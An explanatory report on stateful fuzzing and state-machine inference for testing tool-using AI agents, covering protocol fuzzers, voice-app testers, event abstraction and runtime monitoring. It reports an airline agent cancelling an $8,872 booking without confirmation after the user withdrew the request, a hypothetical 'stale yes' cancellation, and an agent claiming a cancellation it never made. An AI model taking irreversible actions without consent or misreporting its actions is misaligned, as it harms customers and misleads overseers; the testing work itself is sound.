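# Stateful fuzzing of tool-using AI agents with inferred state machines

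## What is a stateful agent, and why do single prompts miss some of its faults?

Stateful fuzzing automatically tests software whose response to an input depends on earlier inputs. An ordinary fuzzer sends a program many altered inputs and checks for misbehaviour. A stateful fuzzer also keeps a model of the conditions the program can be in, usually a small state machine inferred from the program's behaviour. It uses this model to bring the program to a chosen condition before sending the altered input. The method comes from network protocol testing, where a server accepts data only after a handshake. Most of the work applying it to AI agents dates from 2026.

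In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model answers a user's messages and acts on the user's behalf by calling tools, such as a function that looks up or cancels a booking. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, split an agent into the language model and a harness, the surrounding code that provides the tools, manages memory and enforces guardrails. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, the harness has more than 196,000 lines. The agent under test is the whole system, because a fault may be in the harness, a tool, the written policy or the way the model reads that policy, and the user sees only the combined result. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, add that a change to any one part can silently break a workflow in the next release.

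### One turn, step by step

An airline's customer-service agent is one example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs agents with simulated customers, provides such an agent with thirteen tools, a policy document to follow, and a database of users, flights and reservations. Before the agent cancels anything, the policy requires it to learn the customer's user ID, the reservation and the reason, list the details of the action, and obtain an explicit yes.

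Suppose a customer who has already given a user ID writes that her plans have changed and she wants to cancel a reservation. The harness sends the model this message together with the earlier messages, the policy and a description of each tool. The model first emits a structured request that names a tool, `get_reservation_details`, and gives the reservation code as the argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The harness runs the lookup, adds the resulting record to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop may repeat several times before the model produces ordinary text, in this case a question about whether to go ahead. The harness passes the text to the customer, which ends the turn. A session is a series of such turns, from a fresh start to the end of the conversation.

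Some tool calls only read, while others change something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted the actions of agents on τ-bench into these two groups and fitted a regression to see which deviations were associated with failure. Each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent on the airline tasks and by 87 to 96 percent on the retail tasks, depending on the model. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one and a wrong write is very likely to make them differ. But the scoring also reflects a real difference in harm, since a wrong cancellation loses the customer her seat while a wrong lookup wastes only a few seconds.

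The airline's software doesn't stop the wrong cancellation either. Yao and colleagues built some of their rules into the tools as checks and left others to the agent. The rule requiring a yes is only a sentence in the policy, so whether the agent obeys it depends on how it interprets the conversation so far.

### Three layers of session state

Session state is everything from earlier turns that can change the agent's next response. It exists in three places, and each needs a different kind of reset.

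The conversation is the easiest layer of state to clear. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Messages API, through which a developer's code calls the model Claude, is stateless by default, so the harness has to send the full history with every request. The model appears to remember earlier turns only because the harness sends their text again. Emptying the message list therefore resets this layer completely.

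The data that the tools have changed are harder to restore. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose system *Planarian* lets agents and users undo an agent's actions, point out that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update, so a cancelled booking stays cancelled. To bring it back, the tester needs either a snapshot from before the session or a compensating action, which is a further operation that reverses the first. Remote services may offer neither. Partial restoration can also leave data inconsistent. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone rolls back only the local files, the report and the database disagree. The problem is mild for τ-bench, because its databases are plain data files that a tester can reload. For an agent connected to a live reservation system, it is a good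 reason to run the tests on a copy.

Some agents also have memory that outlasts the session by design. With the tool that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the model can ask the harness to create, read, edit and delete files in a directory, and a later conversation picks up from the same files if the harness serves the same store. Anthropic's API also adds an instruction telling the model to view that directory before doing anything else, so a note left over from yesterday's test can shape the very first reply of today's. The remedy is to delete the files or to give every test its own empty store. (Stored memory can also be a target of tests in its own right.)

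An incomplete reset can distort the results of later tests. Suppose a tester clears only the conversation after each test. The first test ends with a booking being cancelled. In the second, the tester opens a new chat, identifies the same customer, asks to cancel the same booking and is told that it is already cancelled. To the tester, the agent has given two different replies to the same two messages, and a state machine built from these sessions will contain a contradiction that came entirely from the database. Lin and colleagues, whose tester sees only the chat, assume that the agent can be reset to a fresh session, but with a deployed agent someone has to make sure that it can.

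### Fuzzing and its vocabulary

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as repeatedly running a program with generated inputs that may be malformed. The term dates from 1989, according to *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact* (2021), a study of fuzzers for network protocols.

Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025) describe the basic fuzzing loop in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*. The fuzzer starts with a collection of seeds, which are stored inputs that people have usually written by hand. It picks a seed, mutates it, and runs the program on the result. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, has 32 mutators, ranging from flipping one random bit to deleting a whole block. If the program crashes, a person inspects the input. If the input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds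 for further mutation. Over millions of rounds, the fuzzer reaches parts of the program that random input would almost never hit. Coverage guides this process, and for ordinary programs it means the share of the code that the tests have run.

The same terms apply to agents with some adjustment. A seed is now typically a whole session. A mutation rewords, drops, repeats or moves a turn. Coverage is the share of some set of behaviours that the tests have exercised, such as the states, the transitions between them or the sequences of tool calls. But agent fuzzers can't run millions of rounds. Lin and colleagues used on average about 1,340 model calls and 52 minutes for one round of boundary testing on an airline agent, which consisted of twelve exploratory sessions and at most fifty tests. With so few tests, a fuzzer cannot count on finding the right sequence of messages by luck.

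Fuzzers also differ in how much information they have about the program they test. A black-box fuzzer has only what an outsider can measure, while a white-box fuzzer has the source code. *WuppieFuzz* (Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues, 2025), which presents a fuzzer for web interfaces, describes greybox access as lying between the two. For an agent, black-box access means messages and replies, and greybox access adds some internal signal such as the tool calls. A fuzzer can still measure coverage without access to the code. When WuppieFuzz has no information from inside the program, it counts the distinct combinations of address, request method and returned status code.

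Rooijakkers and colleagues define a stateful bug as one that a tester can reach only after a sequence of inputs. WuppieFuzz therefore mutates sequences of requests. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact* notes that most earlier research dealt with stateless systems, such as media-processing libraries, whose behaviour depends only on the current input. A fuzzer for stateful systems relies on a model that divides the system's possible conditions into states.

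### The airline agent as a state machine

A common form for such a model is the Mealy machine, a finite state machine that gives an output and moves to a next state for each input. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, define it as a tuple of six parts:

M = (Q, q₀, Σ, O, δ, λ)

Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the state where every session begins. Σ is a finite set of inputs (I in the original notation, but the airline example uses I for something else), and O is a finite set of outputs. The transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q gives the next state, and the output function λ: Q × Σ → O gives the reply.

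Without the reason for cancelling and the rules on which fares qualify, the model of the airline agent has three inputs and four states. The customer can give a valid user ID (I), ask to cancel the booking (C) or say yes (Y). Each arrow marks a move to another state. If an input has no arrow from the current state, the agent stays in that state.

| State | I: gives a valid user ID | C: asks to cancel the booking | Y: says yes |
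|---|---|---|---|
| S0, unidentified | lists bookings → S1 | asks for an ID | asks what is wanted |
| S1, identified | lists bookings | asks for confirmation → S2 | asks what is wanted |
| S2, awaiting confirmation | lists bookings → S1 | repeats the request to confirm | cancels the booking → S3 |
| S3, cancelled | lists bookings | says "already cancelled" | asks what is wanted |

Both functions extend to sequences by applying each input to the state that the previous input led to. The normal, successful session is the sequence I, C, Y, which starts in S0 and ends in S3. The replies are, in order, a list of bookings, a request for confirmation and a cancellation.

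When each prompt is sent in a fresh session, the agent responds to I with the list of bookings, to C with a request for an ID, and to Y by asking what the customer wants. All three replies are correct, but they cover only the top row of the table, three of its twelve cells. Sending more single prompts to fresh sessions will only test that row again, however the prompts are worded.

Suppose that when the agent asks for confirmation, the harness sets a flag to record that a cancellation is pending. If the customer then gives her ID again, perhaps to look over her bookings, the harness should clear the flag and return to S1, but the programmer forgot to implement this. The agent lists the bookings correctly, but the flag is still set, so the customer's next yes cancels the booking, whatever she meant by it. The same fault can arise without a flag if the model treats an earlier question in the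 conversation as still open.

The shortest sequence that exposes this stale yes is I, C, I, Y. With three inputs, none of the 39 shorter sequences shows the fault, and only one of the 81 four-message sequences does. The normal session I, C, Y passes, so a tester who checks the ordinary workflow from end to end will also miss it. Customers can phrase each message in many ways, which makes random testing even less likely to find the fault.

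When the API is stateless, the model receives only what the harness sends, so a tester can put the model into S2 with a single call by sending a fake history that ends with the request for confirmation. This is enough to test the model alone, though it requires access to the API and not just the chat window. The fake history doesn't change the database, the memory files or any flag in the harness, so the agent as a whole has not reached S2.

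Some evidence suggests that agents do worse as a conversation goes on. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine language models on dialogues of three requests each, in which the follow-ups built on earlier turns. The best agent resolved 69.6 percent of the individual requests but completed all three in only 39.8 percent of the dialogues. This gap is weak evidence of a decline, because three independent attempts at 69.6 percent would all succeed only about 34 percent of the time. The stronger evidence is that all nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request. This still does not isolate the effect of state, since the follow-ups may have been harder requests.

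Lin and colleagues documented a case of cancelling without a yes when they used their testing system, AgentEval, to examine an airline agent from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one test, the user asked to cancel a two-passenger business-class round trip, gave a reason, and withdrew the request in the next turn. The agent cancelled the $8,872 booking at once, without stating what it was about to do or asking for confirmation. In the table's terms, it went from S1 to S3 without passing through S2. A single prompt containing the user ID, the booking and the reason might conceivably trigger a failure like this, but a single prompt could not trigger the stale yes.

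To find the stale yes on purpose, a stateful fuzzer has to work out which state the agent is in, how to reach a chosen state from a fresh session, and what to change there. One reply may not be enough to identify the state, because the agent responds to Y in S0, S1 and S3 by asking what is wanted. To reach S2, the fuzzer sends I, then C. Sending Y straight away would only repeat the normal cancellation, but sending a second I before the Y triggers the fault.

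## How do stateful fuzzers for protocols and voice apps use an inferred state machine?

Testers of network servers face the same three tasks. An FTP server, which stores and sends files, refuses to create a directory until the client has given a valid user name and password, so a tester has to log in before fuzzing the directory commands. Before 2020, most testers used one of two approaches. Tools such as BooFuzz followed a state machine that a person had written from the protocol's specification. A specification can run to hundreds of pages, and the server's programmers may have misread it. AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, needed no state machine, but it mutated one file at a time, so testers had to join a whole session into a single file. AFL then treated all the messages alike, and many of its mutations broke the login, after which the server rejected everything that followed.

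A few research tools inferred a state machine before AFLNet did. PULSAR built one from recorded traffic, and MACE learned one by querying the server (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021, *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact*). AFLNet combines state machine inference with AFL's approach to fuzzing (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020, *AFLNET*). It builds its state machine while it fuzzes and uses both the machine and code coverage to decide which message sequences to keep.

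### AFLNet's loop

AFLNet starts from recorded traffic between a real client and the server. In Pham and colleagues' example, the recording contains one session with LightFTP, a small FTP server. The client sends `USER foo`, `PASS foo`, `MKD demo` (which makes a directory), a few more commands and `QUIT`. AFLNet splits the recording into separate requests, using only a rule for where each message begins and ends. It then sends the requests one at a time and reads the three-digit status code in each reply. LightFTP answers `USER` with 331 (password required), `PASS` with 230 (logged in) and `MKD` with 257 (directory created). AFLNet treats each new code as a new state and adds a transition wherever one code follows another, so this one session produces a small state machine.

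Next, AFLNet picks a state to target. It chooses at random until it has gathered enough statistics, then favours states that few of its mutated sequences have visited and states that led to new coverage when it picked them before.

Suppose it picks 331, in which the server is waiting for a password. AFLNet takes a stored sequence M that passes through this state and cuts it into three parts:

M = ⟨M₁, M₂, M₃⟩

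M₁ is the route, the messages that bring a fresh session to the chosen state (here `USER foo`). M₂ is what the client sends in that state (`PASS foo`), and M₃ is the rest of the session. AFLNet mutates only the middle part:

M′ = ⟨M₁, mutate(M₂), M₃⟩

Because M₁ is unchanged, the new sequence still reaches state 331. The mutation can replace, insert, duplicate or delete whole messages, or change single bits and blocks inside them. AFLNet also sends M₃ because, in early experiments, the effect of a changed message sometimes appeared only in later replies.

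In the example, the mutation changes the password to `bar`. The server replies with 530 (not logged in) and gives the same code for every later command until `QUIT`. The state machine has no state for 530 yet, so AFLNet adds one, along with its transitions, and stores M′ as a seed. It would also have kept M′ if the sequence had reached a new branch in the server's code. If the server had crashed, AFLNet would have saved M′ separately as a failure. AFLNet then shuts the server down and starts over.

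The same operation can produce the airline agent's stale yes. If the seed is I, C, Y and the chosen state is S2, then M₁ is I, C and M₂ is Y. Inserting a second I before Y gives I, C, I, Y. AFLNet would keep this sequence because a cancellation straight after a list of bookings is a new transition. It would not report a failure, because nothing has crashed.

Pham and colleagues tested AFLNet on LightFTP and on Live555, a video-streaming server. They compared it with BooFuzz and a version of AFL that could send messages over a network but ignored states, running each fuzzer 20 times for 24 hours. AFLNet covered 121 percent more branches than the stateless version on LightFTP and about 3 percent more on Live555, where the difference was not statistically significant. Pham and colleagues attribute the Live555 result to its state machine, which is shallower and whose undiscovered states are mostly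 error states.

AFLNet exposed four vulnerabilities, including two new ones and one that neither rival fuzzer found. The streaming protocol has a client set up a stream before asking to play it, but the Live555 server also let a client go straight to playing if the set-up request contained a range value. After that shortcut, a message of more than 20,000 bytes could make the server read memory it had already freed. BooFuzz could not take the shortcut because its hand-written model followed the specification, which has no such transition.

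### Learning the whole machine first

A 2022 fuzzer for Bluetooth Low Energy learns a complete Mealy machine for each device before it starts to fuzz. It learns the machine by querying the device, using an algorithm that requires consistent replies. To shorten the learning, its developers reduced the protocol to nine types of message, such as a connection request and a pairing request.

Each test then has three parts: the shortest route to a state, one message with a single altered field (such as a timeout value), and a random run of valid messages. The fuzzer divides at least 1,000 tests evenly among the states, so those that are hard to reach are tested as often as the rest. It also compares every reply with the one the learned machine predicts, so it can flag odd behaviour in a device that keeps running, which AFLNet cannot do. Most mismatches are probably harmless, since a device also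 causes one when it correctly refuses an invalid message.

The developers tested six devices, and four crashed. One crashed during the learning phase, which used only valid messages, after a scan request and two connection requests in a row. With help from the manufacturer, Texas Instruments, the developers traced this fault to the application running on the chip. Five of the six devices also let the other party reduce the encryption key to seven bytes, the shortest length the specification allows, which makes the key easier to guess by brute force.

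Some devices gave different replies to the same messages, often because the radio link had lost or delayed a message. The fuzzer therefore repeated the query and took the most common reply. One chip was still inconsistent on certain sequences, so the developers learned three state machines for it, leaving out pairing requests from the first, feature requests from the second and length requests from the third. Each machine was consistent, but none of them covers a fault that needs all three types of message in one session. Repeated connection requests kept failing on two other chips, so testing on those began only after a connection was in place. Taking the most common reply carries an extra risk with an AI agent, because the rarer reply may be the fault itself.

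### Merging paths that behave alike

AFLNet identifies states by the server's status codes, so it can't distinguish internal conditions that share a code. It would put the airline agent in the same state whenever the agent had just listed the bookings, whether or not a cancellation was still pending. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lists several later fuzzers designed to label states better, including SGFuzz, which tracks the values of certain variables in the server's code, and ChatAFL, which uses a language model to infer the state from the messages.

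*Tango* (Hazimeh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a state by what the program does next. Its fuzzer stores snapshots, which are points in a session it can return to. On an FTP server, it may have one snapshot after one `USER` command and another after two. The server is waiting for a password in both cases, but the second path runs through an error handler, so an ordinary fuzzer counts it as a separate discovery and spends time on both.

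To find such duplicates, Tango takes every input that was interesting at any snapshot and replays it at all of them. It records each response, meaning which code branches ran and how often, in a matrix with one row per snapshot. Snapshots with matching rows form one state. If a snapshot's responses are a subset of another's, Tango puts it in the other snapshot's state. The fuzzer can then divide its time among states, so a state with forty known paths no longer gets forty times as much testing.

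Across network servers and parsers, this merging shrank the queue by 85 to 88 percent on average. However, new snapshots arrive quickly at the start of a campaign, and the fuzzer can then spend most of its time on cross-testing. Hazimeh and colleagues found shortcuts that skip more than half of these tests, but some snapshots then end up in the wrong state.

Tango looks only one input ahead, which would be enough to separate the two conditions in the stale yes. A tester could compare the agent's replies instead of code coverage. The agent shows the same list after the input I as after the sequence I, C, I, but a Y then brings a question in the first case and a cancellation in the second. The number of tests is a bigger obstacle to using this method on agents. Trying thirty inputs on each of thirty snapshots takes 900 tests, far more than the fifty that Lin and colleagues allowed for one round.

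### Does attention to states find more bugs?

Meng and colleagues, a group that includes AFLNet's developers, later tested what each part of the tool contributed by running its variants on 12 server programs, ten times each for 24 hours. Adding state feedback to code feedback increased the number of state transitions AFLNet recorded by an average of nearly 36 times, but increased branch coverage by only 0.01 percent. Most of the growth in transitions came from OpenSSH, which went from about 94 to 30,481, and DNSmasq, which went from about 283 to 27,364. The average gain for the other ten programs was about 72 percent. Meng and colleagues suspect that status codes are a poor definition of state for some of these programs. One program had just three transitions, too few to guide the fuzzer, and the tens of thousands in OpenSSH did not help either.

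State feedback was more useful when the fuzzer had no other feedback. Meng and colleagues also switched off code-coverage feedback and compared a version guided only by the server's replies with one that had no guidance. The guided version reached significantly higher code coverage on six of the 12 programs. On two more, it reached the same coverage about four and six times faster. The remaining four showed almost no difference. A tester who sees only an agent's messages also lacks code-coverage feedback, so these results are the more relevant ones for agents.

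Liu and colleagues studied only how AFLNet picks its next state. On six programs, choosing at random, in rotation or by AFLNet's statistics gave final branch coverage within 1.2 percent of each other. They then wrote a more principled rule based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It did clearly better in selected cases, but the overall improvement was insignificant. AFLNet managed only about 20 executions per second, which is hundreds of times fewer than AFL normally does, though still far more than agent testing does. Liu and colleagues suspect that this low speed was part of the problem, because a careful rule needs data before it can beat a random one.

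Both studies measured coverage and did not count bugs. The best evidence on bugs comes from Hazimeh and colleagues, who added Tango's state inference to AFL++ and ran it on yajl, a JSON parser. The fuzzer triggered one memory bug in 14 of 20 campaigns with state inference, and in only 4 without it. In their wider evaluation, fuzzers covered similar amounts of code with and without the inference, so the coverage studies could have missed a real gain in bugs found. The yajl result, though limited to one bug in one parser, supports spreading effort evenly over well-defined states. It is not evidence that AFLNet's original status-code states would have done as well.

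### Voice apps

Apps for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are closer to AI agents than protocols are, because the user can say anything and the app replies in sentences, without status codes. Li, Bu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VUI Testing of VPA Apps via Behavior Model-Enhanced LLM Agents* that these apps still behave regularly. Each request goes to one fixed handler, a piece of code written for that kind of request. The handler may choose its wording at random from a list, but its function stays the same.

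Earlier testers handled voice apps' varied wording poorly. SkillExplorer used hand-written language rules to respond to the app, and testers of this kind typically look only at the app's latest output. Vitas added a state machine and used it to favour inputs it had seldom tried. But it created a new state for every differently worded sentence, so the machine filled up with duplicates, such as separate states for two ways of offering another film recommendation.

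Li and colleagues' tester, Elevate, has three language-model components. The Observer matches each reply by meaning to a known state or creates a new state. The Generator proposes things a user might say next, and the Planner chooses one. The Planner's prompt includes the part of the state machine around the current state: the available inputs, how often Elevate has used each, and where each one led. The resulting machine is a deterministic finite automaton, which means that each pair of state and input has exactly one next state.

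Simple rules check the output of all three components. One rule keeps the automaton deterministic by prompting the Observer to merge two replies if the same input led to both from the same state and the Observer would record the later one as new. This makes sense for apps with fixed handlers, but for the airline agent it could hide the stale yes by pushing the Observer to treat the harmless question and the wrong cancellation as the same state.

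Li and colleagues compared the testers on 50 Alexa apps, with three trials of up to ten minutes per app. Elevate found an average of 71 problems when it used GPT-4-Turbo and 77 when it used DeepSeek-R1. Vitas found about 53, and a plain chatbot built on the same two models found 19 and 35, respectively. Most of the problems were unexpected exits, in which an app quit without a farewell. Elevate also covered about 12 percentage points more of the known states than Vitas when replies with the same meaning counted as one state.

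In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed the state machine's information from the prompts and left the rest of Elevate unchanged. The average number of problems found fell from 71 to 52 with GPT-4-Turbo and from 77 to 51 with DeepSeek-R1, slightly below Vitas, so the language models alone do not explain Elevate's lead. The choice of apps probably enlarges the effect, though, because the 50 tested were those with the largest state spaces in Elevate's earlier run on 4,000 apps, and a state machine helps most when there are many states to explore.

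Elevate missed about a sixth of the problems that the testers found together. It prioritizes sensible replies, while Vitas and the chatbots often sent strange ones, and some apps quit when they received a nonsensical message. A fuzzer for conversations therefore needs to send some irrelevant messages too.

### What carries over to AI agents

Voice apps behave regularly because their handlers are fixed. An AI agent has no such handlers, and its model can answer the same message with different tool calls. The table compares four assumptions of protocol fuzzing with the conditions in such an agent.

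| Assumption | How protocol fuzzers rely on it | Does an AI agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit response codes | AFLNet reads the state from a code such as 331. For servers without codes, Meng and colleagues suggest changing the program so that it prints its state. | Not in the chat, where replies are free text. Partly, if the tester can see tool calls, because tool names come from a fixed list. |
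| Cheap resets | AFLNet shuts the server down after each sequence and still manages about 20 executions per second. | Partly. The database and stored memory need their own resets, and every session requires slow model calls. |
| Near-deterministic replies | AFLNet assumes that the same messages always cause the same transitions. The Bluetooth fuzzer repeats a query and takes the majority reply. | No. The same messages can lead to different wording or to a different action. |
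| A crash as the sign of failure | AFLNet reports the sequences that crash the server. | Rarely. An agent that cancels a booking without permission carries on as normal, so the tester needs another oracle, a procedure for deciding whether the session passed. |

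## How are messages and tool calls turned into a finite set of symbols?

A tester can infer a state machine only from events that recur. Status codes recur, but an AI agent may ask "What is your reservation code?" in one session and "Please provide the confirmation number" in the next. Lin and colleagues give these as two wordings of the same request, but a program that compares strings treats them as unrelated events. A state machine built from such text would have many duplicate states, as the one built by the voice-app tester Vitas did. It would be little more than a list of the recorded sessions and could not follow a new one.

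Testers first translate the sessions using event abstraction, which maps each message or tool call to one symbol from a finite set. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) represents this mapping as a function φ that takes a message m to an activity a in a finite alphabet A.

The alphabet largely determines which states can appear. Cho and colleagues' method gives each activity exactly one state and adds a start state, so a machine with 17 activities has 18 states. Other methods can split an activity into several states when different events tend to follow it, but none can recover a difference that is missing from the symbols.

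### Fixed rules on structured fields

Cho and colleagues used recorded sessions from twelve public datasets, which include coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. They apply rules to the structured parts of each message in a fixed order. If the message contains a tool call, the tool's name becomes the symbol. Otherwise the symbol comes from an action tag, such as CLICK in a web agent's log, or, if there is no tag, from a command in a code block. A message with none of these gets a symbol made from its role and content type, for example `assistant:text`.

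The rules produced between 6 and 42 symbols per dataset. They take little compute and always turn the same log into the same symbols, but someone has to write them for each dataset. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 different commands into seven categories, such as search and edit.

Rules can also create nearly meaningless states. Of the 25 states in the SWE-agent machine, 16 occur only in failed sessions. All 16 come from rare variants in the parsing of tool output and have names like `user:versioneer`. A fuzzer that favours rarely visited states would spend much of its time on them.

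### Labels written by a language model

Tool names are little help when an agent does nearly everything through one tool. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, studied such an agent. It performs penetration tests, which means that it tries to break into a computer to find its weaknesses, and it does so mostly by typing commands into a terminal. ATLAS has a language model label the commands and their results in three stages:

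1. The model reads batches of steps from all the sessions and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did. An observation category combines the value of the result with the thing it concerns, as in `EXPLOITABLE_FILE`.
2. The model receives the full list of proposed categories and merges those that mean the same thing.
3. The model goes through each session again and gives every step one action category and one observation category from the merged list.

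On one test machine, the agent ran `sudo -l`, which lists the commands a user may run with administrator rights. The output showed that the agent could run any command this way, and the model labelled this `EXPLOITABLE_SUDO`. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues inferred a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition, from 20 labelled sessions. In 30 percent of cases the agent took control of the machine immediately after this observation, and in the rest it explored further first.

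A second experiment gives some evidence that the labels are usable. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a small language model attempt the same break-ins. After each command, the model assigned its step to one of the existing categories, and ATLAS used the chain to suggest what to do next. The small model's successes rose from 3 to 17 in 60 attempts, and those of a slightly larger one from 1 to 23. The labels must have been right often enough for the suggestions to help, but the experiment did not measure their accuracy.

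AgentEval, the black-box tester by Lin and colleagues, labels conversations similarly. A language model reads all the exploratory sessions, writes one shared vocabulary, and gives each turn two labels. The user action is the step the customer takes, such as answering yes. The agent activity is the point in the workflow that the reply creates, such as `request_confirmation`. Replies that differ only in wording should get the same activity and therefore share a place in the graph.

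### Predicates over the situation

Symbols can also describe the situation after an event instead of the event itself. Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, do this with predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. A state is the list of their truth values:

s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v)) ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ

Here v is the full situation, and each φ is one predicate (not the abstraction function of Cho and colleagues).

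In the main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule gives three predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. The values (1, 0, 1) mean the robot has broken the rule. Three predicates allow at most eight states, however many different things the robot does or says.

ProbGuard monitors agents rather than testing them. It learns the probabilities of moving between these states, estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls too low. In simulated household tasks, warning the agent at that point cut the share of unsafe runs from about 41 to 14 percent, while task completion fell from 59 to 48 percent. So a few well-chosen facts can be enough to predict unsafe behavior several steps ahead.

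Someone who knows the domain has to supply the facts. When Cho and colleagues tried ProbGuard on coding and customer-service agents, they had no predicates for these agents, so they used the activities as states. ProbGuard then predicted failures less well than their own method on all five datasets. This is little evidence about how well predicates work, since the test didn't use any, but it shows the difficulty a tester faces when nobody has written them.

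Wang and Wei also remove combinations and transitions that cannot occur, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision has ended the trip. A tester should be careful not to remove states that are forbidden but possible. For example, the airline's policy forbids "cancelled without the customer's agreement", but it can still happen, and it is the state the tester hopes to find.

### One session in three alphabets

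Lin and colleagues give a three-turn session with the airline agent that closely follows the sequence I, C, Y. The table labels this session in all three ways. To record the tool names in the second column, the tester must also be able to see the agent's log. The last column uses four predicates, in this order: the customer is identified, a request to confirm is open, the customer has agreed to this cancellation, and the booking is cancelled.

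| Turn | Fixed rules | Language-model labels | Predicates after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gives her ID and asks to cancel a booking. The agent lists three and asks which one and why. | `user:text`, `get_user_details`, `tool:text`, `assistant:text` | gives ID → lists bookings | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| She names one and says her plans changed. The agent checks it and asks whether to go ahead. | `user:text`, `get_reservation_details`, `tool:text`, `assistant:text` | asks to cancel → requests confirmation | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
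| She says yes. The agent cancels the booking and tells her so. | `user:text`, `cancel_reservation`, `tool:text`, `assistant:text` | confirms → reports completion | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The fixed rules record the cancellation but not the confirmation. All three replies become `assistant:text`, and the customer's yes becomes `user:text`, like everything else she writes. If she had said no and the agent had cancelled anyway, the last row would contain the same four symbols.

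The language-model labels separate S1, where the agent has listed the bookings, from S2, where it is waiting for the user to confirm. But when the model is given only the chat, as in AgentEval, its labels depend on what the agent says it did. If the agent announces a cancellation without calling the tool, its message is still labeled "reports completion".

The predicates make the stale yes easy to spot. After I, C and a second I, the request to confirm is no longer open, so the values return to 1, 0, 0, 0. The final Y then leads to 1, 0, 0, 1, which represents a cancellation the customer never agreed to. The values are hard to compute, because deciding whether a request is still open takes the same judgment that the faulty agent got wrong. In a chat, another language model would probably have to make that decision. Wang and Wei largely avoided this problem, since a simulator can report directly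 whether a stove is on.

### Too coarse and too fine

Suppose the alphabet has one symbol for both listing the bookings and asking for confirmation, and the machine has one state for each symbol. S1 and S2 then become a single state. If customers said yes 60 times in S1 and 40 times in S2, the machine will show that a yes leads to a cancellation 40 percent of the time. The agent looks random, although it did the same thing every time in each real state. A fuzzer also cannot target S2, because the machine no longer contains it.

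Cho and colleagues drew one version of the τ²-bench airline agent with only five symbols. All tool calls share one symbol, so looking up a booking and cancelling one count as the same event. Wang and Wei describe an equivalent problem with predicates. If the predicates leave out something from the past that still matters, the learned probabilities will be biased, and collecting more sessions will not remove the bias.

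When the alphabet is too fine, by contrast, events stop recurring. One graph that AgentEval built for the airline agent has 46 activities and 54 transitions. AgentEval's standard exploration runs twelve sessions of at most six turns, which gives at most 72 replies and 60 steps from one reply to the next. On that budget, at least 48 of the 54 transitions occurred only once. Such a graph can still list places to test, but it contains almost no information about what the agent usually does.

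Whole sessions rarely repeat, even with a small alphabet. The 800 airline sessions that Cho and colleagues used contain 624 different sequences built from just 17 symbols. Their machine could still follow the sessions they had held back, because it only needs each pair of neighbouring symbols to have occurred before. When choosing an alphabet, it is therefore more useful to check how often pairs recur than how often whole sessions do.

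### Tool arguments

Tool-call arguments make the alphabet especially hard to choose. If the symbol for a refund call is only the tool's name, a correct refund of $80 and a mistaken one of $8,000 get the same symbol. If the symbol also includes the amount, nearly every refund gets a new one, so sessions rarely share refund symbols. Booking codes and dates cause the same problem.

Sorting the amounts into ranges keeps the alphabet small, but it would miss a refund of $85 that should have been $80. A predicate such as "the refund equals the price paid" works better because it records the relation that matters instead of the amounts, and it has only two possible values. However, the tester has to know in advance which relation matters and needs access to both numbers.

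Lin and colleagues keep values such as prices and statuses out of the graph. When AgentEval writes a test that repeats a successful session, it copies the values the agent gave into the test's failure criteria, so a different value in a later run counts as a failure. This catches a wrong amount that the agent states in the chat, but not a tool that changes a refund while the agent's replies stay the same.

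### How much does granularity matter?

Cho and colleagues tested four levels of detail for the symbols: the role alone, the role with the content type, the role with the action, and the tool name. They compared how well the resulting machines helped predict whether a session would fail, using AUROC, the probability that a failed session gets a higher risk score than a successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Their default level, role with content type, matched or beat roles alone on 10 of 12 datasets. The gap was at least 0.05 on only four datasets, and on all four, roles alone produced at most three symbols.

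Cho and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to the choice of level. But in the two datasets for which they give full figures, the three finer levels produced the same number of symbols and the same scores, so the test effectively compared only two levels. The count of twelve is also puzzling, since they state elsewhere that only nine datasets have usable outcome labels. In one of the four datasets with a large gap, the last symbol of a session is COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, which gives away the outcome.

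The other three are the customer-service suites of τ²-bench, whose agents are most like the airline example, so detail seems to help for this kind of agent. For SWE-agent, two symbols predicted failure about as well as 18 (0.663 against 0.659).

Replay fitness, the share of steps in a recorded session that a machine can follow, doesn't help in choosing the right level, because a machine that allows almost any step can follow almost any session. It stayed at 0.999 or above at every level Cho and colleagues tried, including the one with two symbols.

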